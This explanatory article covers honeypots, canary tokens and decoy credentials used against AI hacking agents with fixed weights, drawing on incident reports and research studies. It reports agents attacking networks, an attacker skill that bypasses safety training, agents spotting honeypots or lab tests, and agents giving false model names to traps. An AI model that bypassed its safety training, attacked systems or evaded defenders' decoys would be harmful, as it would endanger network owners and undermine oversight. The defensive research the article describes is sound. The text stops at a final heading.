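# Honeypots and defensive deception against AI agents with fixed weights

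## What makes an attacking AI agent predictable

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that a defender sets up for intruders to find and attack. Security teams have used honeypots against people and automated scripts since at least the 1980s. During 2026, AI agents also became common intruders. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to software that lets it run commands on a network. An LLM's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In current attacks the model is normally frozen, meaning that its weights don't change during the attack. Anyone who can get the same model can run it in private, see what it tends to do, and build decoys around those tendencies.

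### How an agent attacks a system

An LLM only turns text into more text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context. The context is the text the model reads when it chooses its next action. It contains the operator's instructions, notes from earlier work and the output of commands so far. At each step of an attack, the model reads the context and writes a tool call, a structured request such as "scan this address for open ports". The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context. This loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or hits a limit.

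The model has weights θ, which stay fixed throughout the attack, and a context cₜ, which changes at each step t. It draws its action aₜ from a probability distribution p_θ(a | cₜ). The harness runs the action, gets an output oₜ, and adds both to the context to form cₜ₊₁. In a long attack, the harness may also cut or summarise older material to make room.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published a detailed record of this loop in July 2026. An attacker based in Zhuhai, China, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent and sent it orders over Telegram. In a session on 7 May, the model began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. It downloaded public exploit code, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to list 84 Langflow servers, and found one running a vulnerable version. The exploit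 failed because it depended on settings that the server lacked. The model wrote "exploitable probably 0. Search for larger-scale vulns" and looked for other targets. It counted installations of ten product families, sorted recent exploit code on GitHub by stars, and chose n8n, another workflow tool, whose exploit had 258 stars and the maximum severity score. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The model sampled about 100 of them, checked the version on roughly 40, and found three vulnerable ones, but failed again because it couldn't find an upload form that was accessible without a login.

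DeepSeek's weights were the same in the n8n and Langflow attempts, but failed commands had added text to the context, and that text led to a different choice. The model also ranked targets by severity score, number of installations and popularity on GitHub. A defender might use this kind of regularity, although a single session can't show how often the model would rank targets this way again.

The autonomous part of this campaign compromised nobody. The attacker's confirmed successes, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers, came from manual work. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its Unit 42 team reported the failures in full.

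A larger campaign came to light in October 2026. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed it to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts that look for weaknesses), to speed up an attack on the IT software firm ConnectWise and its customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group used stolen application credentials to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants (the separate cloud environments of customer organisations), and gained privileged access in under three hours in some attacks. The article also reports that the group's password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logons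 and no successes.

It is unclear how much of this a model decided. The security firm Huntress, which Tom's Hardware also cites, saw the attacker move through tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and took that as a sign of "a script working from a target list". A script doesn't have a model's habits for a defender to study. In a separate campaign against more than 200 organisations, the security firm CrowdStrike found a human operator steering ARTEX agents at key decision points, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Still, ARTEX has spread quickly, and by 25 November Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that had abused it.

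### What stays fixed and what varies

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to identify attacking agents, attributes an agent's behaviour partly to randomness and partly to biases in the weights and the harness. The randomness comes from the model's sampling, the environment, and whatever the context held before the agent encountered the target.

Sampling means that the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and draws one. Two copies of a model with identical contexts can therefore act differently, so a defender can hope to learn only how often a model does something, such as try a password it finds in a file. Such a tendency is part of the model's prior if it is present before the model has seen any evidence from the target.

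An attacker can change an agent's instructions and notes at will. The attacker in the Unit 42 case had written custom "skills", reusable instruction files for tasks such as searching FOFA, and also had a ready-made skill for bypassing a model's safety training. A defender who ran DeepSeek without those files would observe the same weights in a different context.

ARTEX has a more elaborate system for keeping notes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, one model breaks the operator's goal into objectives that the system can verify, and "planner" and "worker" agents then run the attack. The planner reads a shared store of discovered machines and past steps and issues short tasks. A worker carries out each task and writes the results back, which prompts the planner to choose again. The store can outlast a single attack, so the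 system can retain information between attacks even though the weights don't change. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) ran repeated test attacks with one ARTEX installation, and its tools returned records from other tasks in 147 of 176 recorded runs. In 22 of those runs, the records came from an earlier attack on the same vulnerability.

The harness usually stays the same during an attack, though an operator can swap it between attacks. The model can change even during an attack. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, a Japanese account of Microsoft's November analysis, explains that ARTEX works with any LLM, including models modified to remove their safety training. When one provider's quota runs out, ARTEX switches automatically to another provider or key. The attacker may therefore be a mixture of models, even if each model's weights are fixed.

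Tool output matters most for deception because much of it comes from the target. When an agent opens a file or requests a web page, the contents enter its context, so a defender who owns that file or page can write part of the context cₜ without being able to change the weights θ.

### Honeypots and canary tokens

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. This spares the defender a tedious search through ordinary logs, where malicious entries look much like innocent ones. In *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and LLMs, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) describe two purposes for honeypots. One is to occupy attackers who would otherwise attack real systems, and the other is to gather intelligence, which includes noticing a breach sooner.

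*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes Amazon decoy sensors that posed as the APIs of popular LLMs and captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The largest campaign the sensors recorded was stealing credentials for AI models. The agents' messages contained records of their own operations, presumably because a request to a model has to include the context.

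A canary token, also called a honeytoken, is a smaller decoy, such as a credential, file or link, that raises an alert when someone uses it. A defender might leave a fake cloud access key in a configuration file. No legitimate program needs the key, so the first attempt to log in with it shows that an intruder has read the file.

Honeypots and honeytokens suit an attacker that tries whatever it finds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that agentic attack frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they encounter, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). It added that this may change once developers design frameworks for stealth. Microsoft also recommends both devices against the ARTEX framework and lists its own deception product among the options, according to @IT.

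### The defender's argument, step by step

The case for building traps around a frozen model has five steps, and they don't all rest on the same kind of support.

1. **The weights stay fixed during the attack.** This is a fact about how people build and run current LLMs. A developer trains the model first, on large amounts of text and then on curated examples, and a harness afterwards only sends it requests. An attacker could retrain an open model between campaigns, but that produces a different frozen model.
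2. **The defender can often run the same model.** This is empirical and varies from case to case. The attacker in the Unit 42 case reached DeepSeek through its public interface, which a defender can use too. Roh and colleagues ran a local build of ARTEX itself. A privately modified model may be out of reach.
3. **Habits measured in private also appear in real attacks.** This is empirical as well, and it is the least certain step, because the real attacker's instructions, notes and target will differ from those in the test.
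4. **The defender can build a trap on those habits.** Only a trial can settle this. The agent has to reach the bait before it does damage, and legitimate users have to stay clear of it.
5. **The weights will not learn from being caught.** This follows from the first step and needs no experiment. It covers the weights alone: ARTEX's store can keep a record of a failure, and the operator can read about the trap and rewrite the instructions.

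Defenders can run the same model as the attacker only if they know which model it is. Unit 42 knew because the agent, following a Telegram command, started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. Andy Piazza, the team's senior director of threat research, told IT Brew that his researchers could read the configuration files and the instructions to the models. Defenders usually see only the requests that arrive at their own machines and the commands that run there, as Pasquini and colleagues point out.

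A wrong guess about the attacking agent could hurt the defender, because different agents treat the same sort of bait differently. In the tests by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in a simpler setup, never submitted one in 80 runs. The two attackers had different harnesses and briefs, and the researchers captured their answers in different ways, so the difference is weak evidence about the models alone. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that one agent will behave like another that has been tested.

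The same study offers some evidence that defenders can use an attacker's habits to design traps for it. Roh and colleagues included observations of Opus 4.8's attacks in the brief for the decoys, then tested the decoys against Opus 4.8. They also used a router that diverted the attacker to a copy of the application once it revealed itself. The model compromised 5 of 40 real targets with these defences in place, compared with 26 of 40 with no defence. The researchers treat this as a development test because they designed the decoys on the same tasks, and they did not compare the result with simply blocking the attacker.

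Opponents of the approach point out that a model with fixed weights can still know how to spot honeypots. Researchers have published detection methods for about two decades, and an LLM trained on public text has probably absorbed much of that work. Bridges and colleagues describe one project that wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 decoys on the internet. The model can also learn from its context without any change to its weights. Pasquini and colleagues cite the penetration-testing agent Rouxii, which correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases, and in 97% once its prompt listed specific clues. An attacker who expects decoys may therefore be able to adapt the model through its prompt, without retraining it.

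### Long campaigns and AI risk

The dispute matters beyond ordinary crime because some people argue that frozen weights limit how dangerous an AI system could be. In their view, a system that can't learn on the job would lose a long campaign against human defenders, even if it were very capable at the outset. The defenders would study each attack, change their systems and share what they found, while every copy of the AI kept the same tendencies. The argument also requires that notes and instructions be a poor substitute for training, that the system be unable to obtain or train a successor, and that the campaign last long enough for the defenders' learning to matter.

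It also needs defenders who do adapt. Zeltser, a security writer who has watched several waves of deception products rise and fade, thinks deception favours the defender in principle, because intruders usually know the network imperfectly and are likely to run into decoys. But he doubts it will become a mainstream control. A 2026 briefing on AI-driven attacks by the Cloud Security Alliance, the training body SANS and others ranked deception ninth of 11 recommended actions, with a start date in the "next 90 days". Help Net Security reported that in one of the ARTEX intrusions Microsoft has described, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. At that speed a defender has no time to learn during the attack, so only a decoy already in place can help.

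## Finding a model's habits and testing a trap on it

A defender can rehearse an attack by running a model that attackers are likely to use against a private copy of a trap and recording what it does. Rehearsal is only useful if models have habits strong enough to show up in a few dozen runs. Some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from tasks unrelated to hacking, in which researchers gave a model the same request many times and counted how often each answer appeared.

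### Habits in passwords, numbers and names

For its study *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It got only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character password came up 18 times. Irregular estimated that the model's passwords had about 27 bits of unpredictability, which means roughly 134 million guesses. Truly random passwords of that length would have about 98 bits. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model choose unlikely text more often, made little difference. At the highest value Anthropic allows, the most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

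The same pattern appears when models pick numbers. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial models for six random numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each. Each model's most common set made up between 22.5% and 68% of its valid answers. If the picks were random, the chance of any set repeating in 200 answers would be about one in 700. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells AI-visibility measurement, did not rule out that some providers had stored and resent earlier answers, which would also produce repeats. But the finding fits a broader test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), which asked 11 models to sample from 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed on every distribution.

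Telling a model to avoid its most common answer may only make another answer common. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It picked 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Something similar happens with names in fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), the name "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of nearly 20,000 stories by several models. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, banned the most common names, and the models settled on others. An attacker who forbids one predictable action might likewise get another predictable action, though none of these studies tested attacks.

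Much of this repetition seems to come from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. In all 15 usable pairs of models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the instruction-tuned model gave less evenly spread numbers than the model before tuning. Jang and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-2, through its later training. They scored how far its answers were from the distribution they had requested, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The gap grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the finished one. They also added fractions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model, and its answers bunched together more as the fraction increased. This suggests that the habit is in the weights.

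The same experiments give a reason to observe a model instead of asking it what it would do. GPT-4o could describe a requested distribution almost perfectly in a single answer, but its separate answers bunched together. A model's account of how it would attack a server may predict its behavior just as poorly.

Habits also change with wording and tools. Grok 4.5 gave its most common set of numbers in 8% of its answers to a plain request and in 72% when the prompt mentioned a lottery. Irregular found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically ran a proper random generator when a user asked Opus 4.6 to "generate" a password, but the model made up the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. A defender who tests a model only in a chat window could therefore find a habit that disappears once the model has tools.

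### Retired model names

Pasquini and colleagues found a habit of this kind during simulated attacks. Their traps imitated services holding deployment keys and other valuables, and required each caller to state which model it ran on. Agents often named an old model that its provider no longer served. Of the 15 models tested, 13 gave claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 and 12 gave GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that these names are common in training data, or that some models learned them by training on other models' output.

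Across three traps, the agents made 16,925 declarations, and 7,854 (46%) gave a name other than the model's own. The 46% includes placeholders such as "x", which ten models sent, and vague answers such as "claude". A few runs with many declarations also strongly affect the figure. One run of Grok 4.6 sent 123 declarations under 69 different strings, partly because the trap rejected names it detected as false and let the agent try again.

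The results are clearer when counted by run. An agent gave at least one false name in 32% of runs and its true name at some point in 89%. A touch rate should also count runs. Ten attempts to use a decoy password within one attack share a context, so they are much weaker evidence of a habit than one attempt in each of ten attacks.

The trap's wording can also create a habit. Pasquini and colleagues advise against showing an example of a valid model name, because agents copy it almost every time. A defender who didn't notice this would mistake the effect of the example for a tendency of the model.

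### The rehearsal procedure

A rehearsal uses such observations to test a particular trap. It has six steps, which Pasquini and colleagues mostly followed.

1. Choose candidate models and harnesses. They combined the models most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many LLMs, with models that had already turned up in real attacks. They ran these in three popular harnesses, and added Claude Code for one model.
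2. Vary the task and its wording. Their agents received one of seven tasks, such as collecting credentials, copying sensitive data or getting in quietly. Each task had five wordings, and the researchers picked one at random for each run.
3. Run the attacks on an isolated copy of the trap. In their design runs, every agent started in a fresh container (a disposable, walled-off computing environment) with Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with hacking tools. The target sat on a private network.
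4. Record what each agent saw as well as what it touched. An agent that never opened the file holding a decoy password had no chance to use it, so that run tells the defender about where the bait sits and nothing about its appeal.
5. Revise the trap and repeat the attacks with the same models and harnesses, so that a change in the result is more likely to come from the revision.
6. Retest the finished trap on models, harnesses and tasks that played no part in its design.

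A defender usually can't replay a run exactly, so they have to start many independent sessions and count the outcomes. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that the commercial coding harnesses in its tests don't let users set a seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, and that their providers' models don't return the same text each time at default settings.

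Testing a trap also requires real systems to compare it with. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) presents a test framework built around 16 small web applications. An AI agent attacks a simulated version of each application, which serves as the honeypot. With the same instructions, it also attacks real versions, some of them vulnerable. If the agent can't break into a vulnerable application, its failure against the honeypot means little. Attacks on the real applications also show how often the agent mistakes a genuine system for a decoy. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, identified honeypots more often than the other agents did, but it also called real applications honeypots at a similarly high rate.

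The framework also tests harmless requests, which matters because a trap shouldn't interfere with ordinary use. In one variation, Vero and colleagues told the honeypot's LLM to slip instructions into its replies whenever a request seemed to come from an AI attacker. The LLM also slipped them into replies to harmless requests, and its average score on the functional tests fell from 84% to 62%. In another variation, they told the honeypot to convince attackers that they couldn't hack it. Attackers stayed longer, sending 102 requests on average instead of 79, but they also identified the honeypot in 45% of runs instead of 24%. A defender who tracked only visit length would have counted this change as a success.

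### An automated design loop

Pasquini and colleagues used LLM agents for much of the design work. A designer agent running on Claude Opus 5 writes the first version of the trap, using a description of what makes a trap useful and a shared memory of lessons from earlier designs. Attack runs are expensive, so before one starts, a critic running on the same model looks for unrealistic details and the designer fixes them.

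For each trap, the researchers then chose the five models that had been hardest to tell apart and assigned each one a harness, which it kept in every round. Each model attacked three times per round, for a total of 15 attacks per round.

A judge, also an LLM agent, then tries to work out which attacker produced each record, without seeing the answers for the records it has to classify. If it can't separate the attackers, the trap isn't drawing out enough of their differences. Scoring the trap this way suits the researchers' aim of identifying the attacking model. A defender who only wants to catch intruders could keep the rest of the loop and score each version of the trap by its touch rate.

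After each attack, the researchers interview the attacker. They preserve its context and send it a message as if from its operator, asking whether it thought the target was a honeypot and why it acted as it did. A reviser agent reads the interviews and the judge's report, changes the trap, and adds any general lessons to the shared memory. The loop then repeats, up to a fixed limit.

Interviews take little effort, but the questions can prompt suspicions that the agent didn't express during the attack. In a separate test of one trap, no agent treated the request for its model name as hostile during the attack, but two of nine cited it as suspicious when asked about the trap afterwards. What an agent writes during the attack is therefore better evidence of what deterred it.

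The researchers say the loop was critical to producing traps that separate models well. They don't compare its traps with ones made without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The loop's practical advantage is that a defender can rerun it when new models appear or when attackers learn about an old trap.

### How many runs a touch rate needs

Suppose that an agent touches a piece of bait in 27 of 30 runs. The observed touch rate is 90%, but the true rate, meaning the share over an unlimited number of similar runs, could be a good deal lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p in n runs, its two ends are:

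(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 30, the formula gives (0.964 ± 0.125) / 1.128, or about 74% to 97%. If the agent touched the bait in 90 of 100 runs, the interval would narrow to between 83% and 94%.

Bait that goes untouched in a test may also have a true touch rate above zero. For 0 touches in 30 runs, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 11%. Bait with a true touch rate of 10% would go untouched in 30 runs about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is 0.04. Pasquini and colleagues planted an instruction asking agents to report their model, and no agent gave its own name in 30 runs. That result rules out a high success rate for the instruction on those models, but not an occasional success.

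The intervals become very wide when a defender looks at one model at a time, because each model attacks only three times per round in the design loop. If a model touches the bait all three times, the 95% interval for its touch rate runs from 44% to 100%. Three runs may expose an obvious flaw in a trap, but they are too few to measure how well it works.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and share one underlying rate, which often isn't true when they involve several models. Suppose five models get six runs each, and four touch the bait every time while the fifth does so in three runs. The total is again 27 out of 30, but it doesn't show that one model ignores the bait half the time. A defender who wants to know how a sixth model would behave will usually learn more by testing more models than by repeating runs with the first five. In one experiment, Pasquini and colleagues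 allowed for this by calculating uncertainty across models instead of across runs.

Revising a trap adds another source of error, because a defender who tries many versions will tend to keep one that scored well by luck. If ten versions all had a true touch rate of 80%, the chance that at least one would be touched in 27 or more of 30 runs is about 73%. The defender should test the chosen version on a fresh set of runs and report the rate from those runs alone.

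### Where rehearsals go wrong

A trap that works in the rehearsal harness may fail in another, even with the same model. For instance, Hermes Agent hides the middle of some credentials before the model reads them, while Claude Code shows them whole, so a decoy credential that works in rehearsals with Claude Code might fail in Hermes Agent. Vero and colleagues also found large differences between harnesses. Against a simple scripted honeypot, Gemini 3 Flash sent an average of 12 requests in the researchers' own small harness and 51 in Gemini CLI. Different limits may explain part of the gap, since one harness allowed 50 steps and the other an hour, but an attacker's harness will also have its own limits.

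Holding back some harnesses for the final test helps only if the designer hasn't already used them. Pasquini and colleagues left whole harnesses and tasks out of the training data for the classifier that identifies models, then tested it on the excluded runs. But they had already tuned the traps in their design loop on models from the same group of 15. Their tests are good evidence that the classifier works on an unfamiliar harness or task, but weaker evidence that the traps would work on unfamiliar models.

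Agents can also recognise a test from details of the laboratory setup. In the same researchers' comparison of ways to ask for a model's name, agents in 20 of 60 runs looked up the name of the target machine and found the word "trap" in it. The researchers left those runs out when they assessed whether agents had become suspicious. A defender can avoid this problem by checking machine names, network records and file paths for such clues before the first run. The defender can also search the agents' messages afterwards for signs that they recognised a test.

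Pasquini and colleagues had limited coverage of proprietary models because the most capable ones refused the attack tasks. They could include Claude Opus 5 only because they belonged to a programme that gives access for cybersecurity work. A refusal doesn't show whether the model would touch the bait, so it shouldn't count towards the touch rate. But dropping the models that refuse will skew the rehearsal towards open models. Approved access doesn't fully solve this, because instructions for bypassing safety training, like those in the Unit 42 case, could change how the model behaves once the attack begins.

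Sometimes the defender can't get the attacker's model, because the attacker has modified it privately or it is too new. The best remaining option is to test bait on a wide range of other models and prefer what works on most of them. A little evidence from real attacks suggests this can work. In a small trial, Pasquini and colleagues put some of their traps on the internet, and one identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which they had used in their experiments. They describe such catches as sparse so far.

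## Canary tokens and decoy credentials

Decoy credentials suit rehearsals well because the defender doesn't have to build a whole system around them. In published tests, AI models have often taken this kind of bait, sometimes right after writing that it looked like a trap. The protection this gives depends on how the defender responds to the alert.

### From planting to revocation

Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* explains how to use Canarytokens, a free service from the security firm Thinkst. The defender picks a type of token, gives an address for alerts, and receives a file, link, key or hostname to plant. A decoy Amazon Web Services key, for instance, could go in a file called credentials.legacy next to the real credentials. When someone tries the key, Thinkst sees the attempt in Amazon's activity logs and sends an alert, which may include the time, the caller's network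 address and the software that made the request.

The alert does not stop the intruder. The decoy key opens nothing of value, but the intruder may have found real credentials in the same place. The defender has to work out where the decoy was, cut off the intruder's access and replace any real credentials stored nearby. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* also advises keeping the used token as evidence and planting a new one at once.

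In April 2025, a canary token exposed an attack on Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software. According to Wiz's *Grafana GitHub Action attempted supply chain attack*, the attacker exploited a badly configured automated job on GitHub to extract credentials, then tested them with TruffleHog, a tool that searches for leaked secrets and checks which ones work. TruffleHog queried AWS for the account each key belonged to. One key was a canary, so the query triggered an alert that showed Grafana's team where the attacker had got in. The team replaced the stolen tokens, and Grafana Labs (2025) reported high confidence that the intrusion had reached only five repositories. The attack predates the AI campaigns of 2026, but TruffleHog tests keys the same way whether a person or an agent runs it.

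Alert delays matter more against an agent. Zeltser warns that Thinkst's AWS alerts can arrive 2 to 30 minutes after the attacker's action. Tracebit's *AI agents vs canaries* reports on 951 attacks by ten models in a test AWS environment, where agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator privileges. Canaries triggered a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of those runs, with a median lead of 8 minutes. A further ten-minute delay would have eliminated the lead in at least half of the cases. Tracebit sells canaries, so it has an interest in these figures.

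Tracebit's later *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) shows that alerts achieve little if nobody acts on them. The baseline environment contained standard canaries, yet agents reached at least one of their objectives in 70 of 71 runs, and within five minutes in 41 of them. A graphic on the same page labels this baseline "without deception" and shows the attacker moving undetected, which understates the value of ordinary canaries and makes the company's newer product look better.

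### Type, place and conspicuousness

The type of token determines what the intruder must do to set it off. A link raises an alert when someone fetches it, a hostname when software looks up its address, and a document when someone opens it. A decoy key raises an alert only when someone tries to use it, so an agent that reads the key without using it goes unnoticed. The defender could also monitor the file that holds the key, but then a backup program or a curious employee might cause an alert. An agent that extracts a document's text with a script, without opening the file in Word, may not trigger the token.

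Zeltser recommends putting decoys where attackers expect to find something valuable but legitimate users rarely look. His examples include a backup copy of a cloud configuration file, an unused setting on a cloud function, and a note in a storage bucket that lists "admin" credentials for diagnostics. He also suggests adding a decoy entry to an AI agent's configuration that points to a fake server for MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools). An intruder who reads the configuration might try to connect. If each machine has its own decoy key, defenders can also tell from the alert which machine the intruder has reached. Tracebit offers to provide a separate decoy key for every pod, a small group of containers, in a Kubernetes cluster.

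Bait also has to fit its surroundings. Tracebit's *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* notes that an AI attacker can search large amounts of data for details that stand out, such as a credential nobody has used for six months. It also calls offensive AI agents "an existential threat" to a company like Tracebit, which is a reason to read its favourable results with care.

It is harder to decide how obvious the bait should be. Researchers distinguish enticing bait, which promises something the attacker wants, from conspicuous bait, which is easy to find. A file called passwords.txt is both, and a wary person may avoid it for that reason. Researchers have given people and AI models the same questionnaire on this question, so their answers can be compared.

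### The questionnaire for people

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner et al., 2024) showed 47 people text that an attacker might see while exploring a web application, such as a list of files or a server's reply to a request. Participants could mark any line as something they would attack or as a trap they would avoid. Of the 174 texts, 80 were neutral, 23 contained a real weakness and 71 contained bait. Participants took the bait if they marked at least one line containing it for attack.

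People took the bait in 37% of their answers and recognised it as a trap in 15%. They marked a real weakness for attack in 44% of answers, but also marked something for attack in 44% of answers to neutral texts, which means many of their marks were guesses.

The kind of bait mattered a lot. People marked private-key.pem for attack in 66% of answers and backup.tar.gz in 61%. They marked passwords.txt for attack in 46% of answers and as a trap in 49%. They rarely marked a decoy logging address as either. Kahlhofer and colleagues concluded that bait should be neither too obvious nor too well hidden.

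The study also tested whether bait draws people away from real weaknesses. The same participants saw a weakness once alone and once with bait added. Across 216 pairs, they marked the weakness 87 times without bait and 68 times with it, a 22% drop. The test used only five kinds of bait, and only two had a statistically significant effect individually.

### The questionnaire for models

Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security firm Horizon3.ai, gave the same 174 texts to 21 models from ten providers for *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). The company's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports 10,962 decisions, or three per model for each text. The models took the bait in 78.5% of cases, more than twice the rate for people, and the gap appeared in every category.

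| Where the bait was | People who took it | Models that took it |
|---|---|---|
| List of files | 42% | 82% |
| Configuration file for an Apache web server | 54% | 87% |
| Server's replies | 36% | 84% |
| Requests to the server | 30% | 70% |
| All bait | 37% | 78.5% |

Obvious bait worked especially well, with models taking conspicuous credentials and keys 83% to 100% of the time. The white paper contrasts this with people who "recognize" the same bait 46% to 66% of the time, but those figures match the rates at which people in the earlier study attacked it. The gap between models and people is therefore smaller than the wording implies, though still large.

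Rates for individual models ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The white paper concludes that greater capability doesn't make a model more resistant, but the rate fell across Claude Opus versions, from 92% for 4.6 to 77% for 4.7 and 73% for 4.8. GPT-5.5 also took the bait less often than GPT-5.4, at 72% against 82%. Kimi's rate rose from 61% for K2 Thinking to 92% for K2.5. These results don't establish a trend, but a defender shouldn't assume that the next model will be as easy to catch. Tracebit also says that it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

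### Recognising bait and taking it anyway

When a model wrote that it suspected a trap, it attacked the trap anyway 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. One model called passwords.txt an obvious honeypot and still marked it for attack. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and took 68%.

Across the models, the rank correlation between recognising traps and avoiding them was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The white paper concludes that recognition is essentially unrelated to resistance. But the reported p-value of 0.73 fits a correlation of this size across only 21 models, which would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.5. The data don't show that recognition helps, but they don't rule out a moderate link.

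It is also unclear how often the models correctly identified the bait line. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 labelled lines 11 and 12 as honeypot-style canaries, then attacked the actual bait on line 10. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 questioned whether a very old version of Apache was a honeypot and decided to probe it. The original questionnaire lists that version as a real weakness, so this quotation alone doesn't show that the model took bait.

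The instructions probably also encouraged the models to discuss traps, because they had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. An attacking agent normally gets a goal such as finding credentials, and may never consider whether a file is bait. The questionnaire has also been public since 2024, so some of the models may have seen it in training.

### Detection without diversion

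Kahlhofer and colleagues saw people attack real weaknesses less often when bait was present, but the models showed no such drop. With bait present, the models marked real weaknesses 9.9% more often, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Overall they found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. An agent that attacks both the bait and the real target will set off the alarm, but the bait won't have protected the target. The white paper therefore recommends canaries for detection and advises defenders not to rely on them to draw an agent away.

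The questionnaire is a weak test of both conclusions because the models lost nothing by marking a line. A model could mark the bait and the weakness in the same answer, whereas an agent in a real attack uses time, money and context on each thing it tries. The scoring rule also favours anyone who marks a lot of lines, since one mark on the bait is enough to count. The white paper doesn't report how many lines the models marked or how often they attacked neutral texts, so some of the gap between models and people may reflect the models marking more lines.

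The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) lists further limits of the study in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. Each model answered one fixed prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory, and the questions covered only the early stage of an attack, when the intruder is looking around. The study itself calls for a repeat with a harness.

The comparison with people is loose as well. The human answers came from the 2024 study, whose participants the white paper calls "red-teamers", people who attack systems to test them. But most were security professionals who build products, and 12 played in hacking competitions. Horizon3 also has something to gain from the result, since it sells automated security testing and promotes deception as a defence. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, its chief executive said that well-placed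 deception could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", though he also said that a capable attacker may recognise it.

A warning may have a different effect on a live agent. In Tracebit's tests, telling agents that there might be deception cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. This doesn't directly contradict Horizon3's questionnaire, which measured whether the model chose the bait rather than whether an attack succeeded. A warned agent might avoid real targets along with decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) adapts the questionnaire to test for this, asking a model for its next action with and without a warning.

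### Live agents take less bait

Agents that had to act on their choices took the bait less often than models answering a questionnaire. *AgentLSD* (2026) placed decoy addresses and honeytokens in hacking challenges and recorded whether agents requested any of them. Gemma-4 31B did so in 39% of runs, GPT-OSS 120B in 47% and DeepSeek-V4 in 57%. In Horizon3's questionnaire, GPT-OSS 120B had taken 79% of the bait. The two figures for GPT-OSS 120B aren't strictly comparable because the bait and scoring differed, but a defender would be unwise to expect the questionnaire's rates on a real network.

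These results also give some evidence against the claim that bait doesn't divert AI attackers, since some agents seem to get stuck on it while others try it and move on. DeepSeek-V4 solved 87% of the challenges in runs where it took the bait and 85% where it didn't, so the bait didn't appear to hurt its performance. GPT-OSS 120B solved 28% when it took the bait and 65% when it didn't. It typically spent about 14 steps on decoys, while each of the other models spent about 4. Runs that were already going badly may have been more likely to end up at a decoy, which would explain part of the difference in its solve rate. Gemma and DeepSeek agents often appeared to recognise the deception after touching it, which is too late to avoid an alert.

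### Bait beside the path and bait on it

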